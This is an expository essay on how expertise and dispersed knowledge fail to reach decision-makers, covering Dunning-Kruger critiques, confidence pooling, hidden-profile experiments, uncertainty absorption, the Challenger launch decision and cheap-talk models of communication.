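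Dunning later turned from how people judge themselves to how they judge others. His selective review, *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), described the "flawed evaluator", who must judge other people's expertise while having imperfect expertise themselves. He argued that most people therefore fail to recognise genius and superior ideas, and that organisations have trouble identifying their most expert members and their best advice.

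A simple calculation shows why the best performers might be the hardest to identify. Suppose a student who gets 9 of the 20 grammar questions right uses her own answers as the key when she marks other people's tests. A perfect test matches her key on 9 questions, so she gives it 9 out of 20. A test identical to hers gets 20. She also marks down other weak students, because two people who both get a question wrong often choose different wrong answers, so her marks still contain some information. But when an answer differs from hers, she cannot tell whether it is better or worse, and the best student gives the most answers that are better than hers.

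Real evaluators mark less mechanically than this, and a good explanation can show them that their own answers were wrong. Someone arguing about grammar can appeal to a rule, but the nurse cannot fully explain her judgement, so she has less to appeal to when the director disagrees.

### What the criticism leaves standing

Statisticians have a serious objection to Kruger and Dunning's famous result. An article in Scientific American points out that people in the bottom quarter have, by definition, an average rank of about the 12.5th percentile, so they have far more room to guess too high than too low. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate their rank by 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate theirs by 22.5. A graph of these guesses would look much like the one Kruger and Dunning published, even though no group had more insight than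 any other. The actual guesses in their study were similar, with the bottom quarter guessing the 61st percentile and the top quarter the 70th.

Luck adds to the effect. Some students land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so a sensible estimate of their ability will look too high. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They replied that regression to the mean, as statisticians call it, would produce errors of similar size at the top and the bottom, whereas the errors at the bottom were much larger. But their reply holds only if guesses centre on the 50th percentile. Most people believe they are somewhat above average, which makes errors larger at the bottom and smaller at the top.

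*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) compared 929 people's intelligence test scores with their estimates of their own intelligence, using methods designed to avoid the artefact. It found no significant evidence that less able people were worse at judging themselves. It is therefore doubtful, at least as a general law, that incompetent people are uniquely blind to their incompetence.

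The marking result is more reliable because it compares the marks people gave with other people's scores and doesn't depend on the markers' opinions of themselves. If some students were in the bottom quarter only through bad luck, they would have marked better than the truly weak ones, so luck should have reduced the difference between the groups. Still, the finding is modest, comes from 36 students at one university, and was only just statistically significant. A correlation of 0.37 also means that the weak students could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent. Their failure to revise their own estimates is weaker evidence, since a small change could easily go undetected in a group of 17.

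In a further study, Kruger and Dunning found that a short lesson in logic helped weak performers see how badly they had done on a logic test. This agrees with Cohen and Levinthal's view that the remedy is to learn something about the subject.

### Pooling two judgements

So far the evaluator has judged the holder's answer by his own opinion. He could instead combine the two opinions, giving more weight to that of the more confident person. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) determined how well this can work.

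In their experiments, two people watched the same two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately decided which display contained the patch. If they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. The researchers then measured the sensitivity of each person and of the pair, which is how steeply choices shift towards the correct display as the contrast difference grows.

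Their model treats each person's impression as the true difference, d, plus random noise. A person with less noise has a higher sensitivity, s, which can be simplified to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The two people cannot compare raw impressions, but they can communicate their confidence, which the model defines as the size of the impression divided by the standard deviation of that person's noise. They add up their confidences, counting confidence in one display as positive and in the other as negative, and choose the display the total favours.

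One person's confidence is on average d × s₁ and the other's is d × s₂, so the total averages d × (s₁ + s₂). Each confidence has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and two independent noises of that size add up to one with a standard deviation of √2. The pair therefore behaves like a single person with this sensitivity:

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two people with equal sensitivity s have a joint sensitivity of 2s/√2, which is about 1.41 times what either has alone. If one is much weaker, including that person increases the sum very little, but the noise still grows by a factor of √2. The pair is more sensitive than its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

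If two people have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3, adding their confidences gives a joint sensitivity of 1.3/√2, or 0.92, so the better person would have done better alone. But the weaker person's impressions are still useful. If the pair knew how reliable each of them was, they could multiply each confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. The joint sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), or 1.04, higher than either person's own. The table shows how often each method would pick the right display when d is 1.

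| Who decides | Sensitivity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker person alone | 0.30 | 62% |
| Pair, adding confidences | 0.92 | 82% |
| Stronger person alone | 1.00 | 84% |
| Pair, weighting by known reliability | 1.04 | 85% |

Both people in the model are honest, want the right answer, and know how strong an impression is by their own standards. The loss comes from not knowing who is reliable. If the true difference is either +1 or −1, a confidence of 1 multiplies the odds on an answer by about 7.4 when it comes from the stronger person, but by only 1.8 when it comes from the weaker one. A listener who does not know the speakers has to treat both answers alike.

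The experiments supported the model. Pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better member. When the researchers made the two very unequal by adding visual noise to one person's display, the pair did worse than its better member. The gain depended on talking, since pairs who learned only each other's choices and whether these were correct did not benefit.

The model compares the pair with its stronger member, but a director who has the last word would otherwise decide alone, so the relevant baseline is his own sensitivity. If his is 0.3 and the nurse's is 1.0, even naive pooling, which gives her an equal say, raises the sensitivity of the decision from 0.3 to 0.92. Knowing that she is more reliable would add comparatively little, but he may have no way of knowing which of them is more reliable.

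Confidence can also be badly calibrated. If the weaker person sounds twice as sure as he should, his noisy impression counts double and the joint sensitivity falls to (1.0 + 2 × 0.3)/√5, or about 0.72. Conditions in the laboratory task are also more favorable than in a hospital. Both people see the same displays, and the noise in their impressions is assumed to be independent. They also learn what the other means by "fairly sure" over many trials with known answers, whereas the nurse and the director may never find out who was right about even one patient.

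### Treating unequal partners as equals

In *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making across Cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) used a similar visual task in Denmark, Iran and China to test whether people learn who is more reliable when they have the chance. They estimated how much weight each person gave to their partner's opinion and compared it with the weight that would have produced the most accurate joint decisions.

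In all three countries, people gave their partner's opinion and their own nearly equal weight, however much they differed in ability. So weaker members gave their partner's opinion too little weight, and stronger members gave it too much. This continued when the researchers showed both people how accurate each had been, or paid them for accurate joint decisions.

So people may ignore a record of who has been right, the obvious remedy, even when they can see it. The reason is unclear. They may be reluctant to claim superiority or admit inferiority, or they may dislike repeatedly overruling a partner. The participants were strangers of equal standing, and a director might not feel the same pull to treat a nurse as an equal. He would more likely give his own opinion too much weight, as the weaker partners already did in the laboratory.

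### Facts that only one person has

Committee members have to bring up what they know before the group can weigh it. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced a test of whether they do, which psychologists now call a hidden profile. The researchers divide the facts so that each member starts with a misleading picture, although the group has everything it needs.

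For example, suppose four people must choose between two candidates. Ann has eight merits and four faults, and Bob has four merits and four faults, so Ann is better. All four people know Ann's faults and Bob's merits. But each person knows only one of Bob's faults and only two of Ann's merits, a different two for each person. Each therefore sees two merits and four faults in Ann, and four merits and one fault in Bob. They can discover that Ann is better only by telling each other what the rest do not know.

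Groups usually fail to pool facts that only some members know. In the original experiment, groups of students chose among three candidates for student body president. More than four in five groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the facts. Fewer than one in five did when the facts were divided so that members had to pool them to see who was best, an arrangement called a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had full information. They also mentioned more of the shared facts than of the facts known to one member, by about two standard deviations. Groups that mentioned a larger share of the unshared facts tended to decide better.

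Chance is part of the explanation. If each of the four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them has a 30 per cent chance of coming up. A fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance, because the probability that they all fail to mention it is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. This difference arises even if nobody prefers shared facts or holds anything back.

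Better sharing would not solve the whole problem. *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) found that people who had formed a first impression from partial facts often stayed with the wrong candidate even after receiving all the facts. They judged facts that supported their first choice to be more important and more believable.

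The facts in these experiments are easy to state, unlike much of what the nurse knows. If she mentioned her fold in a meeting, nobody else there could confirm it, whereas several colleagues would probably agree with a remark about the disinfectant.

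## What happens to knowledge as it moves up an organisation

Suppose the head nurse believes what the nurse has told her about the fold. She cannot pass on the experience of treating 200 patients, so she writes in a monthly report to the chief nurse that a different way of folding dressings may reduce infections. The chief nurse reads thirty such reports and tells the director that wound care is satisfactory and that staff have made some suggestions. Both summaries are honest, but the director does not learn that he has a decision to make about how dressings are folded.

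In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Organisations can hardly avoid this, because nobody at the top has time to read everything. But recipients cannot check the inference, so they have to judge the conclusion mainly by how much they trust the sender and what they know of the sender's leanings. If they accept it, they have to accept it more or less as it stands. For example, someone told only that a measure "may reduce infections" cannot tell whether the claim rests on three patients or 200.

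Weak evidence may disappear altogether. Suppose that ten nurses on ten wards had each used the fold on 20 patients, none of whom developed the infection. Twenty such patients multiply the odds by about 2.7, so each head nurse would raise their probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 380 and would sensibly leave the fold out of their report. The ten wards together have as much evidence as the single nurse with 200 patients, but none of the ten reports the director receives mentions the fold.

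### Why staff stop gathering what they cannot pass on

March and Simon described people leaving out evidence they had. The economist Jeremy Stein argued in *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000; final version 2002) that a hierarchy can also discourage staff from gathering evidence in the first place.

His argument depends on a distinction between hard and soft information. A bank can check the income on a mortgage applicant's tax returns without meeting her, which makes that information hard. Only the person who produced soft information can directly verify it. A loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company may come to believe that she is honest, prudent and hard-working, but he cannot document this in a report. Stein later wrote that he took the idea from Hayek.

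Stein wanted to explain why banks that merge tend to cut their lending to small businesses, even though the loans they give up are profitable on average. He imagined a loan officer in Little Rock. If the officer runs his own small bank, he can count on having money to lend, so he can use what he learns about local firms. If he works for a large bank, a superior may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and move the money there. He cannot talk her out of it, because she cannot check what he knows, and every officer in the model wants more capital and would praise his clients whatever he had found. His research is then wasted, and because he can foresee this, he does less of it.

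A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the incentive weakens. The officer has two units of capital and two applicants, each equally likely to be good or bad. A good firm returns 10 on one unit and 16 on two, and a bad firm returns 2 on one unit. If the officer doesn't know which firms are good, he lends one unit to each and earns 12 on average. If he does know, he can put both units into the good firm when exactly one applicant is good, which raises his average to 14. His research is therefore worth 2, but only 1 if his superior moves his capital to Tulsa half the time.

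With hard information the effect can reverse. An officer who can prove that his clients are sound can win a larger share of the bank's capital, so he may do more research than he would if he ran his own bank. Stein thought that staff who can turn soft information into hard by documenting it would also spend too much time on reports and too little on getting to know their clients. A superior who responds to uncertainty absorption by demanding all the evidence could therefore make matters worse, because she would receive thick files about whatever is easiest to document.

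### What a distant superior takes from a loan file

In *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, Liberti and Mian (2008; journal version 2009) measured how much weight superiors gave to each kind of information. They obtained the files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each client, one of 26 loan officers collected audited figures, such as profits and debts, then visited the firm and scored it on 18 matters of judgement. For example, a score of 3 for "professionalism" meant that the firm had professional managers in some key positions, and a 5 meant that it had them in all key positions.

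Someone at one of five levels then decided how much to lend. The loan officer was at the lowest level and decided about a quarter of the cases. Those at the top worked at larger headquarters offices, sometimes abroad. The bank's manual set the level in advance, based on facts such as the size of the loan requested, so the officer could not choose who would read his file.

The table converts the basic estimates into percentages that show how much more credit a client received if it scored one standard deviation better on one kind of information and the same on the other.

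| Information in the file | Decision at the two lowest levels | Decision at the three highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer's subjective scores | +51% | −2% |
| Audited figures and firm size | −4% | +123% |

Near the loan officer, credit decisions followed his judgement, and the audited figures had no further influence. At higher levels, the reverse was true. The bank sent larger and riskier clients to higher levels, which could have produced this pattern by itself. But a large shift remained when Liberti and Mian allowed for all the manual's rules and compared only clients of the same loan officer.

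The change came abruptly between the second and third levels. People at the second level always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and those at the fourth and fifth never did. Liberti and Mian therefore think that physical distance matters more than rank. The 54 cases decided at the third level provide a direct test, because only some of those superiors worked in the officer's branch. Those who worked elsewhere gave clearly more weight to audited figures. They also appeared to give less weight to the subjective scores, but that difference was smaller than its margin of error. Scores from officers with at least seven years at the bank kept more of their influence at higher levels, although this result is not statistically significant if officers are divided at the median of six years.

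Strictly speaking, these files contain no soft information, since nobody can write it down. A score of 5 for professionalism records the conclusion the officer drew from his visits and interviews, but not his uncertainty about it. Distant superiors may have lacked the absorptive capacity to interpret such scores, or the officers may have taken less trouble over scores that someone else would use, as Stein's argument predicts. The study cannot separate these explanations. Liberti and Mian consider deliberate distortion less likely, because it should already have had an effect at the second level.

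Ignoring the officers' judgement did no detectable harm, as clients whose loans had gone to high levels did not later default more often than the others. This evidence is weak, because Argentina's economic crisis of 2001 affected firms of every quality. A reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India provided better evidence. *How organizational hierarchy affects information production* (2019) found that branches with more hierarchy rationed credit, offered more standardised contracts and made loans that performed worse. Hierarchy did better where corruption was common, because a superior who disregards what she cannot verify is harder to cheat.

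### The night before the Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a useful test of these ideas, because investigators asked the people involved what each had said and heard.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked segments. Their maker, Morton Thiokol, sealed each joint with two flexible O-rings, the second as a backup. During a launch in January 1985, after unusually cold weather in Florida, hot gas got past the first ring in two joints. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards and found the grease between the rings burnt black. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly suspected that the cold had made them too stiff to seal in time.

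His colleague Arnold Thompson tested this by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*, report that the ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Other evidence conflicted with this. Gas also got past a ring on a launch in October 1985 at 75°F, although it left less soot and the soot was grey. The joints had also held in four test firings on the ground with rings between 47°F and 50°F.

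In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president for engineering in writing that the problem could kill a crew. Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters in August, and NASA decided to keep flying while engineers worked on a new design.

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. That evening Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with NASA staff, and the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against any launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986) that he had no data to quantify it, "but I did say I knew that it was ...". When someone brought up the October launch at 75°F, he answered that the soot from the cold launch had been much worse, and they asked him again for data.

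George Hardy, a senior engineer at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, argued that Thiokol's data did not change NASA's reasons for accepting the joint. Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men gave up when they saw they were getting nowhere, and neither had authority to stop the launch. The managers discussed tests in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed. The most senior of them, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers approved the launch. A joint in the right-hand booster failed the next morning, and all seven people on board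 died.

The officials with the final say knew nothing of the argument. Before each flight, Thiokol certified to project managers such as Mulloy that its boosters were ready. The project managers certified the same to the shuttle programme's manager, who reported to headquarters. After damage to a joint in 1985, NASA had put a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy had waived it six times in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, neither the programme's manager nor the head of space flight at headquarters knew of the constraint or the waivers. The O-ring problem does not appear in the "several inches of paper" that certified the flight. The Commission also found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA had played them down in briefings for management. This is uncertainty absorption in writing, because an official who read that the boosters were ready could not tell that anyone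 had doubted it.

### Could the engineers have stated what they knew?

Explanations of the decision differ over whether the engineers could have put what they knew into a form that would have stopped the launch. The Rogers Commission blamed a process that kept facts from the people at the top. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), blamed rules of evidence that engineers and managers shared. Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had presented conclusive evidence badly. Robison and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to him.

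| Account | What went wrong | Could the engineers have stated what they knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers Commission | The warning did not reach the top officials | Yes, and they did |
| Vaughan | Qualitative judgement did not count as evidence | Yes, but not in the form that the rules required |
| Tufte | The charts did not relate damage to temperature | Yes, fully, in one graph |
| Robison and colleagues | NASA demanded proof of danger from people who lacked the data | They could give a reason for caution, but not the size of the risk |

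The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. This is plausible, since they did not have to understand O-rings to see that the manufacturer's own engineers opposed the launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he had decided not to take the matter higher, although a colleague had recommended it. But Hardy and Mulloy heard the engineers' case at length and were not convinced. Better reporting would have helped only if the officials above them had been more cautious than Hardy and Mulloy.

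In Vaughan's account, the managers were following NASA's normal standards for a technical argument, which called for numbers. Boisjoly's best evidence was the colour and extent of some burnt grease. This evidence was not tacit, since he could describe it precisely and had photographs, but he could not get from black grease to a probability of failure. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes the commission's chairman, William Rogers, making a similar complaint, that the process served to "eliminate the elements of judgment and good sense".

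Lund's testimony, however, raises a difficulty for Vaughan. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening had to prove that it was not. If he was right, NASA was not applying its normal standards. But Brian Russell, also of Thiokol, remembered the call as very much like an ordinary readiness review, so the participants disagreed about whether it was unusual.

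Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, because only one of the six joints of this type on the two boosters did. Even perfect knowledge of the joints would have produced only a probability of failure.

Tufte thought the engineers could have shown the danger clearly. They had sent NASA 13 charts, at most one of which related temperature to damage. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the earlier flights and left out the flights without damage, which are needed to tell whether cold makes a difference. Tufte plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights and found that damage rose as the temperature fell. He was sure nobody would have dared to launch after seeing this graph. If he was right, the knowledge was dispersed rather than tacit, and someone only had to gather one figure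 from the records of each flight.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have those figures. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985 but had not received them. They also object that Tufte's graph measures damage to the rings, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal. Finally, they say that the graph mixes ring and air temperatures. For the flight of January 1985, Tufte used the calculated ring temperature of 53°F, although the air was at 64°F, but for most other flights he used the air temperature. If they are right, plotting temperatures consistently would move the January 1985 flight, which was the worst, away from the cold end and make the trend look much less striking.

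Although one of these writers was defending his own conduct, they admit that two flights are weak evidence of a correlation and that the engineers could have presented their case better. In their view, the engineers were arguing that nobody knew what would happen at 29°F and that this was reason enough to wait, not that they knew cold caused the leaks.

This seems to be the most convincing account of the evening itself. Lund's recommendation stated that argument in one sentence, and NASA rejected it because it was an argument from ignorance. But the account does not fully answer Tufte's point, because the launch temperatures were on record and NASA and Thiokol had about four months after Boisjoly's request to collect them.

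### Warnings that look clear afterwards

The Phoenix memo is a clearer case of dispersed knowledge. In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and the New York office that a surprising number of men of interest to investigators were studying aviation in Arizona. He suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and asked headquarters to compile a list of schools and consult other agencies. The few people who read the memo saw it as one agent's theory, and no manager at headquarters saw it before the attacks of 11 September. In August, agents in Minneapolis who did not know of the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had aroused his instructors' suspicions. Each report looked minor on its own. The 9/11 Commission (2004) did not think that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought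 it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

Both cases are famous because disasters followed the warnings. They cannot show how often an official should believe such a warning, because that depends on how many similar warnings were wrong, which the usual accounts do not count. For Challenger there is at least a partial record. Five shuttle flights succeeded between Thiokol's briefing of August 1985 and the accident. They were poor evidence that the engineers worried too much, though a NASA manager might have seen them that way. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, five in a row would succeed 59 per cent of the time.

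How sure an official needs to be also depends on how much delay or work heeding the warning would involve. Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk "for a few hours of schedule", and a slight increase in risk would have justified a delay that short. But a limit of 53°F would have applied to later flights too, and Mulloy objected that NASA might then be unable to launch until April. The FBI would have had to send agents to flight schools all over the country, and put as much work into every other theory that looked equally good in July 2001. Histories of the two disasters tend to leave out this delay and work because they begin with the warning that turned out to be right.

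## Economic models of communication between unequal parties

Economists have modelled conflicts of interest and gaps in competence separately, so we can work out how much knowledge each keeps from the evaluator and what might reduce the loss.

### When the holder wants a different action

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of conflicting motives. The holder learns a fact, called the state, and sends the evaluator a message about it. The evaluator then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because sending it does not itself change the holder's payoff and the evaluator cannot check it.

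In the usual numerical version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The evaluator wants his action to equal the state, and his loss is the square of the difference between them. The holder wants the action to exceed the state by b, which is her bias. For example, a head of department may always want a few more extra staff than the director would think right if he knew what she knows about the department's needs. Suppose b is 0.05.

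If the decision-maker took exact reports at face value, the sender would report 0.55 when the state was 0.50. He would foresee this and subtract 0.05 from whatever she reported, so she would report 0.60 instead, and he would have to subtract more. No system of exact reports can therefore be credible, but a system of up to three vague messages, each covering a range of states, can be.

| Message | States in which she sends it | His action |
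|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If the state is 0.40, the sender would like an action of 0.45. Saying "medium" leads to an action of 0.30 and saying "high" leads to 0.733, which is further from what she wants, so she says "medium". She reports honestly because the messages are too vague to let her exaggerate a little. At the boundary of 0.467 she would like 0.517, which is halfway between the two actions, so she is indifferent between the messages.

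For this to hold at every boundary, each range has to be 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one below it. There can't be a fourth message, because even if the lowest range had no width, the other three would need widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1.

Without any message, the evaluator would choose 0.5 and his expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With three messages it is about 0.016, so even a biased holder reduces his expected loss by about four-fifths. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, he learns nothing from her.

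The holder is also worse off, with an expected loss of about 0.018 instead of the 0.0025 she would face if the decision-maker could see the state. She would gladly promise not to exaggerate, but he has no reason to believe her. He could avoid the problem by letting her decide, which the economist Wouter Dessein later compared with listening to her, or by consulting a second adviser with opposing interests.

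Crawford and Sobel assume that the evaluator knows how biased the holder is, understands every message, and knows what to do once he knows the state. A large competence gap makes all three assumptions doubtful, especially the last. If the holder has no bias (b = 0), the model allows perfect communication, so it cannot explain why the nurse fails to convince a director who wants fewer infections as much as she does.

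When an evaluator learns something about the subject himself, the knowledge holder's messages may become less informative. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds this in a model where the evaluator has an imperfect source of his own. One plausible reason is that he relies less on what the holder says, so she has less to fear from exaggerating.

### When they agree but use words differently

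Blume and Board's *Language Barriers* (2013) concentrates on cases with no conflict of interest. In its model, each person's vocabulary is private, so neither knows which messages the other can use or understand.

An invented example with the same scale and squared loss shows the effect. A nurse reports how ill a patient is, and the doctor wants to match the treatment to it. Half the nurses say "mild", "moderate" or "severe", and the other half say only "mild" or "severe". The doctor would take "mild" to mean 0.17 on average if he knew that the nurse used three words, and 0.25 if he knew that she used two. Because he does not know, his best guess is about 0.22, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

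His expected loss is about 0.016, roughly the same as with the biased head of department, even though nobody here wants to mislead anyone. Most of the loss comes from having so few words, and his uncertainty about who uses which words adds about 8 per cent.

The nurse's word "mild" mixes information about the patient with information about the nurse's vocabulary, which Blume and Board call "indeterminacy of meaning". They found that this mixing occurs even when the two people make the best possible use of an imperfectly shared language. Communication usually remains possible, but it can suffer severely even when both people know that each has enough words to communicate. The listener's vocabulary also matters. In a working-paper version, Board and Blume distinguish the states that a message indicates from the actions it leads to, which depend on whether the listener can decode it.

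The doctor in this example knows the word "moderate" and how many nurses use it. But when the competence gap is large, the evaluator may not know that a distinction exists. A director who has never heard that people fold dressings in different ways will not wonder which fold a nurse means when she says she dressed a wound.

### Codes that suit one unit

Organisations develop their own vocabularies, which the economist Kenneth Arrow called codes in 1974. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2006; journal version 2007), Crémer, Garicano and Prat worked out which code is best. In their model, a salesman describes a client's problem to an engineer, but people can learn only a limited number of words, so some words must cover several problems. The engineer must then find out which of these the client has, which takes longer if the word is vague. The best code has precise words for common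 problems and vague words for rare ones.

The same reasoning applies to two hospital wards that have only two words for three complications. On the surgical ward, 80 per cent of cases are infections, 10 per cent are bleeding and 10 per cent are confusion. On the geriatric ward, 80 per cent are confusion and the other two make up 10 per cent each. A specialist who hears a word has to check every complication it covers.

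The surgical ward does best with one word for infection and another for everything else. The specialist then averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 checks per case. The geriatric ward can also average 1.2 with a separate word for confusion. But if it used the surgical ward's words, 90 per cent of its cases would fall under "everything else" and its average would be 1.9. If both wards have the same number of cases, the best common code results in an average of 1.55 checks per case, compared with 1.2 when each ward uses its own code.

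Crémer and colleagues conclude that units should share a code when cooperation is valuable and vagueness does little harm. Otherwise, the units can keep separate codes and either hire a manager to translate or stop cooperating. In their basic model, mixing shared and separate words is never best, but they admit this result is too strong.

They illustrate the danger with an accident in April 1994, when two American Air Force fighters shot down two American Army helicopters over Iraq and killed everyone on board. The Air Force used "aircraft" to include helicopters, but Army pilots did not. The Air Force pilots therefore expected no American helicopters in the no-fly zone, while the Army pilots did not think they were breaking the order about aircraft. The two services also had different understandings of the rules for the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft. Neither side had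 reason to ask what the other meant, because both used familiar words.

A code built around frequent events makes it especially hard to report an unusual observation precisely. The hospital's reports have precise terms for infections and falls, but the nurse's fold has to go under a general heading such as "staff suggestions".

In this model, vagueness only slows the engineer down. He can always find the exact problem by working through the possibilities, because he recognises it when he sees it. The director could read every item under "staff suggestions" and still overlook the fold. A translator would help only if she could recognise the fold's importance herself.

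Some field evidence suggests that a shared language matters. *Language Barriers in Multinationals and Knowledge Transfers*, by Guillouet, Khandelwal and colleagues, reports that offering free English courses to local managers at multinational firms in Myanmar increased their interactions with their foreign superiors. More conversation is necessary for passing on knowledge, but it does not prove that the superiors passed any on.

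### Understanding takes effort on both sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (2004; journal version 2005), in *Modes of Communication*, objected that economists had treated information as either impossible to check or checkable without effort. Their example is a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader who has only a minute, or who knows little mathematics, has to judge the theorem by its author's reputation. A mathematician with a free afternoon can check the proof, so for that reader it is hard, or verifiable, information.

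In one economic model of communication, the sender puts an effort x into explaining and the receiver puts an effort y into listening, both between 0 and 1. The chance that the receiver understands is x × y. If a nurse explains with an effort of 0.9 and her director listens with an effort of 0.2, the chance is 0.18. Raising her effort to 1 would increase it only to 0.20, while doubling his would increase it to 0.36.

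Because communication depends on the product of the two people's efforts, each gains less from trying when the other tries less. A director who expects a muddled explanation listens less carefully, and a nurse who expects him not to listen prepares less. If getting started takes effort, such as arranging a meeting, a small drop in what either person stands to gain can end communication altogether.

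Much depends on whether the receiver has to understand a proposal to act on it. A nurse who will use the fold must learn how to do it, but the director only has to approve it. Suppose a change is worth 10 to him if it is good and −30 if it is bad. The nurse wants the change either way and does not know whether it is good for him. He can expect to gain from approving it without understanding it only if he thinks it is more than 75 per cent likely to be good.

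When her proposals have a 74 per cent chance of suiting him, he approves only those he understands, so she has to explain them. With efforts of 0.8 and 0.6, he understands 48 per cent of the time and gains 0.74 × 0.48 × 10, or about 3.6, before subtracting anything for his effort in listening. At 76 per cent, he approves without an explanation. She stops giving one, since it could only lead him to refuse, and his average gain falls to 0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 30, or 0.4. He can therefore be worse off with a nurse whose proposals are more likely to suit him.

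If the person proposing a change knows whether it is good for the decision-maker, the decision-maker can treat a failed explanation as a bad sign, so she has to keep explaining her good proposals. This would work badly with tacit knowledge, because a nurse who could not put her skill into words would fail to explain even a good proposal, and the decision-maker would count that against it.

A receiver who cannot follow the content can still look at cues, which are facts about the sender's credibility rather than the issue. Dewatripont and Tirole found that a bad cue reduces the effort the sender and receiver put into the issue itself. A good cue increases it, unless the cue is so good that the receiver approves without listening. They cite psychological experiments in which the quality of the argument mattered more to people with a large personal stake, and the expertise of the source mattered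 more to people with a small one.

A sender may also deliberately supply too much information. Managers can give a board so much minor information that it does not find the sensitive issues in time. A very short file would look suspicious, but a long one might be justified, because some questions take many pages to explain. A board with time to read only part of the file cannot tell whether its length is justified or meant to hide something, and may approve the proposal if it expects most proposals to be good.

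The director in this model can always understand more by trying harder. When the competence gap is large, however, his effort may have a ceiling. If his effort can't exceed 0.2, his chance of understanding can't either, whatever the nurse does. Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that he can tell whether he has understood. The results for weak students in Kruger and Dunning's follow-up give some reason to doubt this. Even cues take some competence to read. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that an anthropologist can easily assess another anthropologist's CV, but an economist would first have to find out which journals are good.

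### Advice about one point on an unknown path

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert knows one number that the evaluator does not, so he could learn everything she knows from an exact recommendation. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, objected that this view of expertise is too simple, because a single recommendation "can render a layperson an expert". When a doctor recommends a treatment, the patient does not learn what the other treatments would do.

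*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) models expertise as knowledge of the outcome of every possible action. Suppose that a patient's blood pressure is too high. Larger doses of a drug lower it on average, but irregularly, so a slightly larger dose sometimes leaves it higher. The graph of pressure against dose follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with a steady trend. The doctor knows the entire graph for this patient, but the patient knows only his present pressure, the trend and how irregular the path is.

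The patient wants his blood pressure to reach his target exactly. The doctor would get the blame if he fainted, so she prefers a pressure that is b above the target, and she recommends the smallest dose that achieves it. The patient knows that she has done this and that some larger dose would almost certainly suit him better, but he does not know which.

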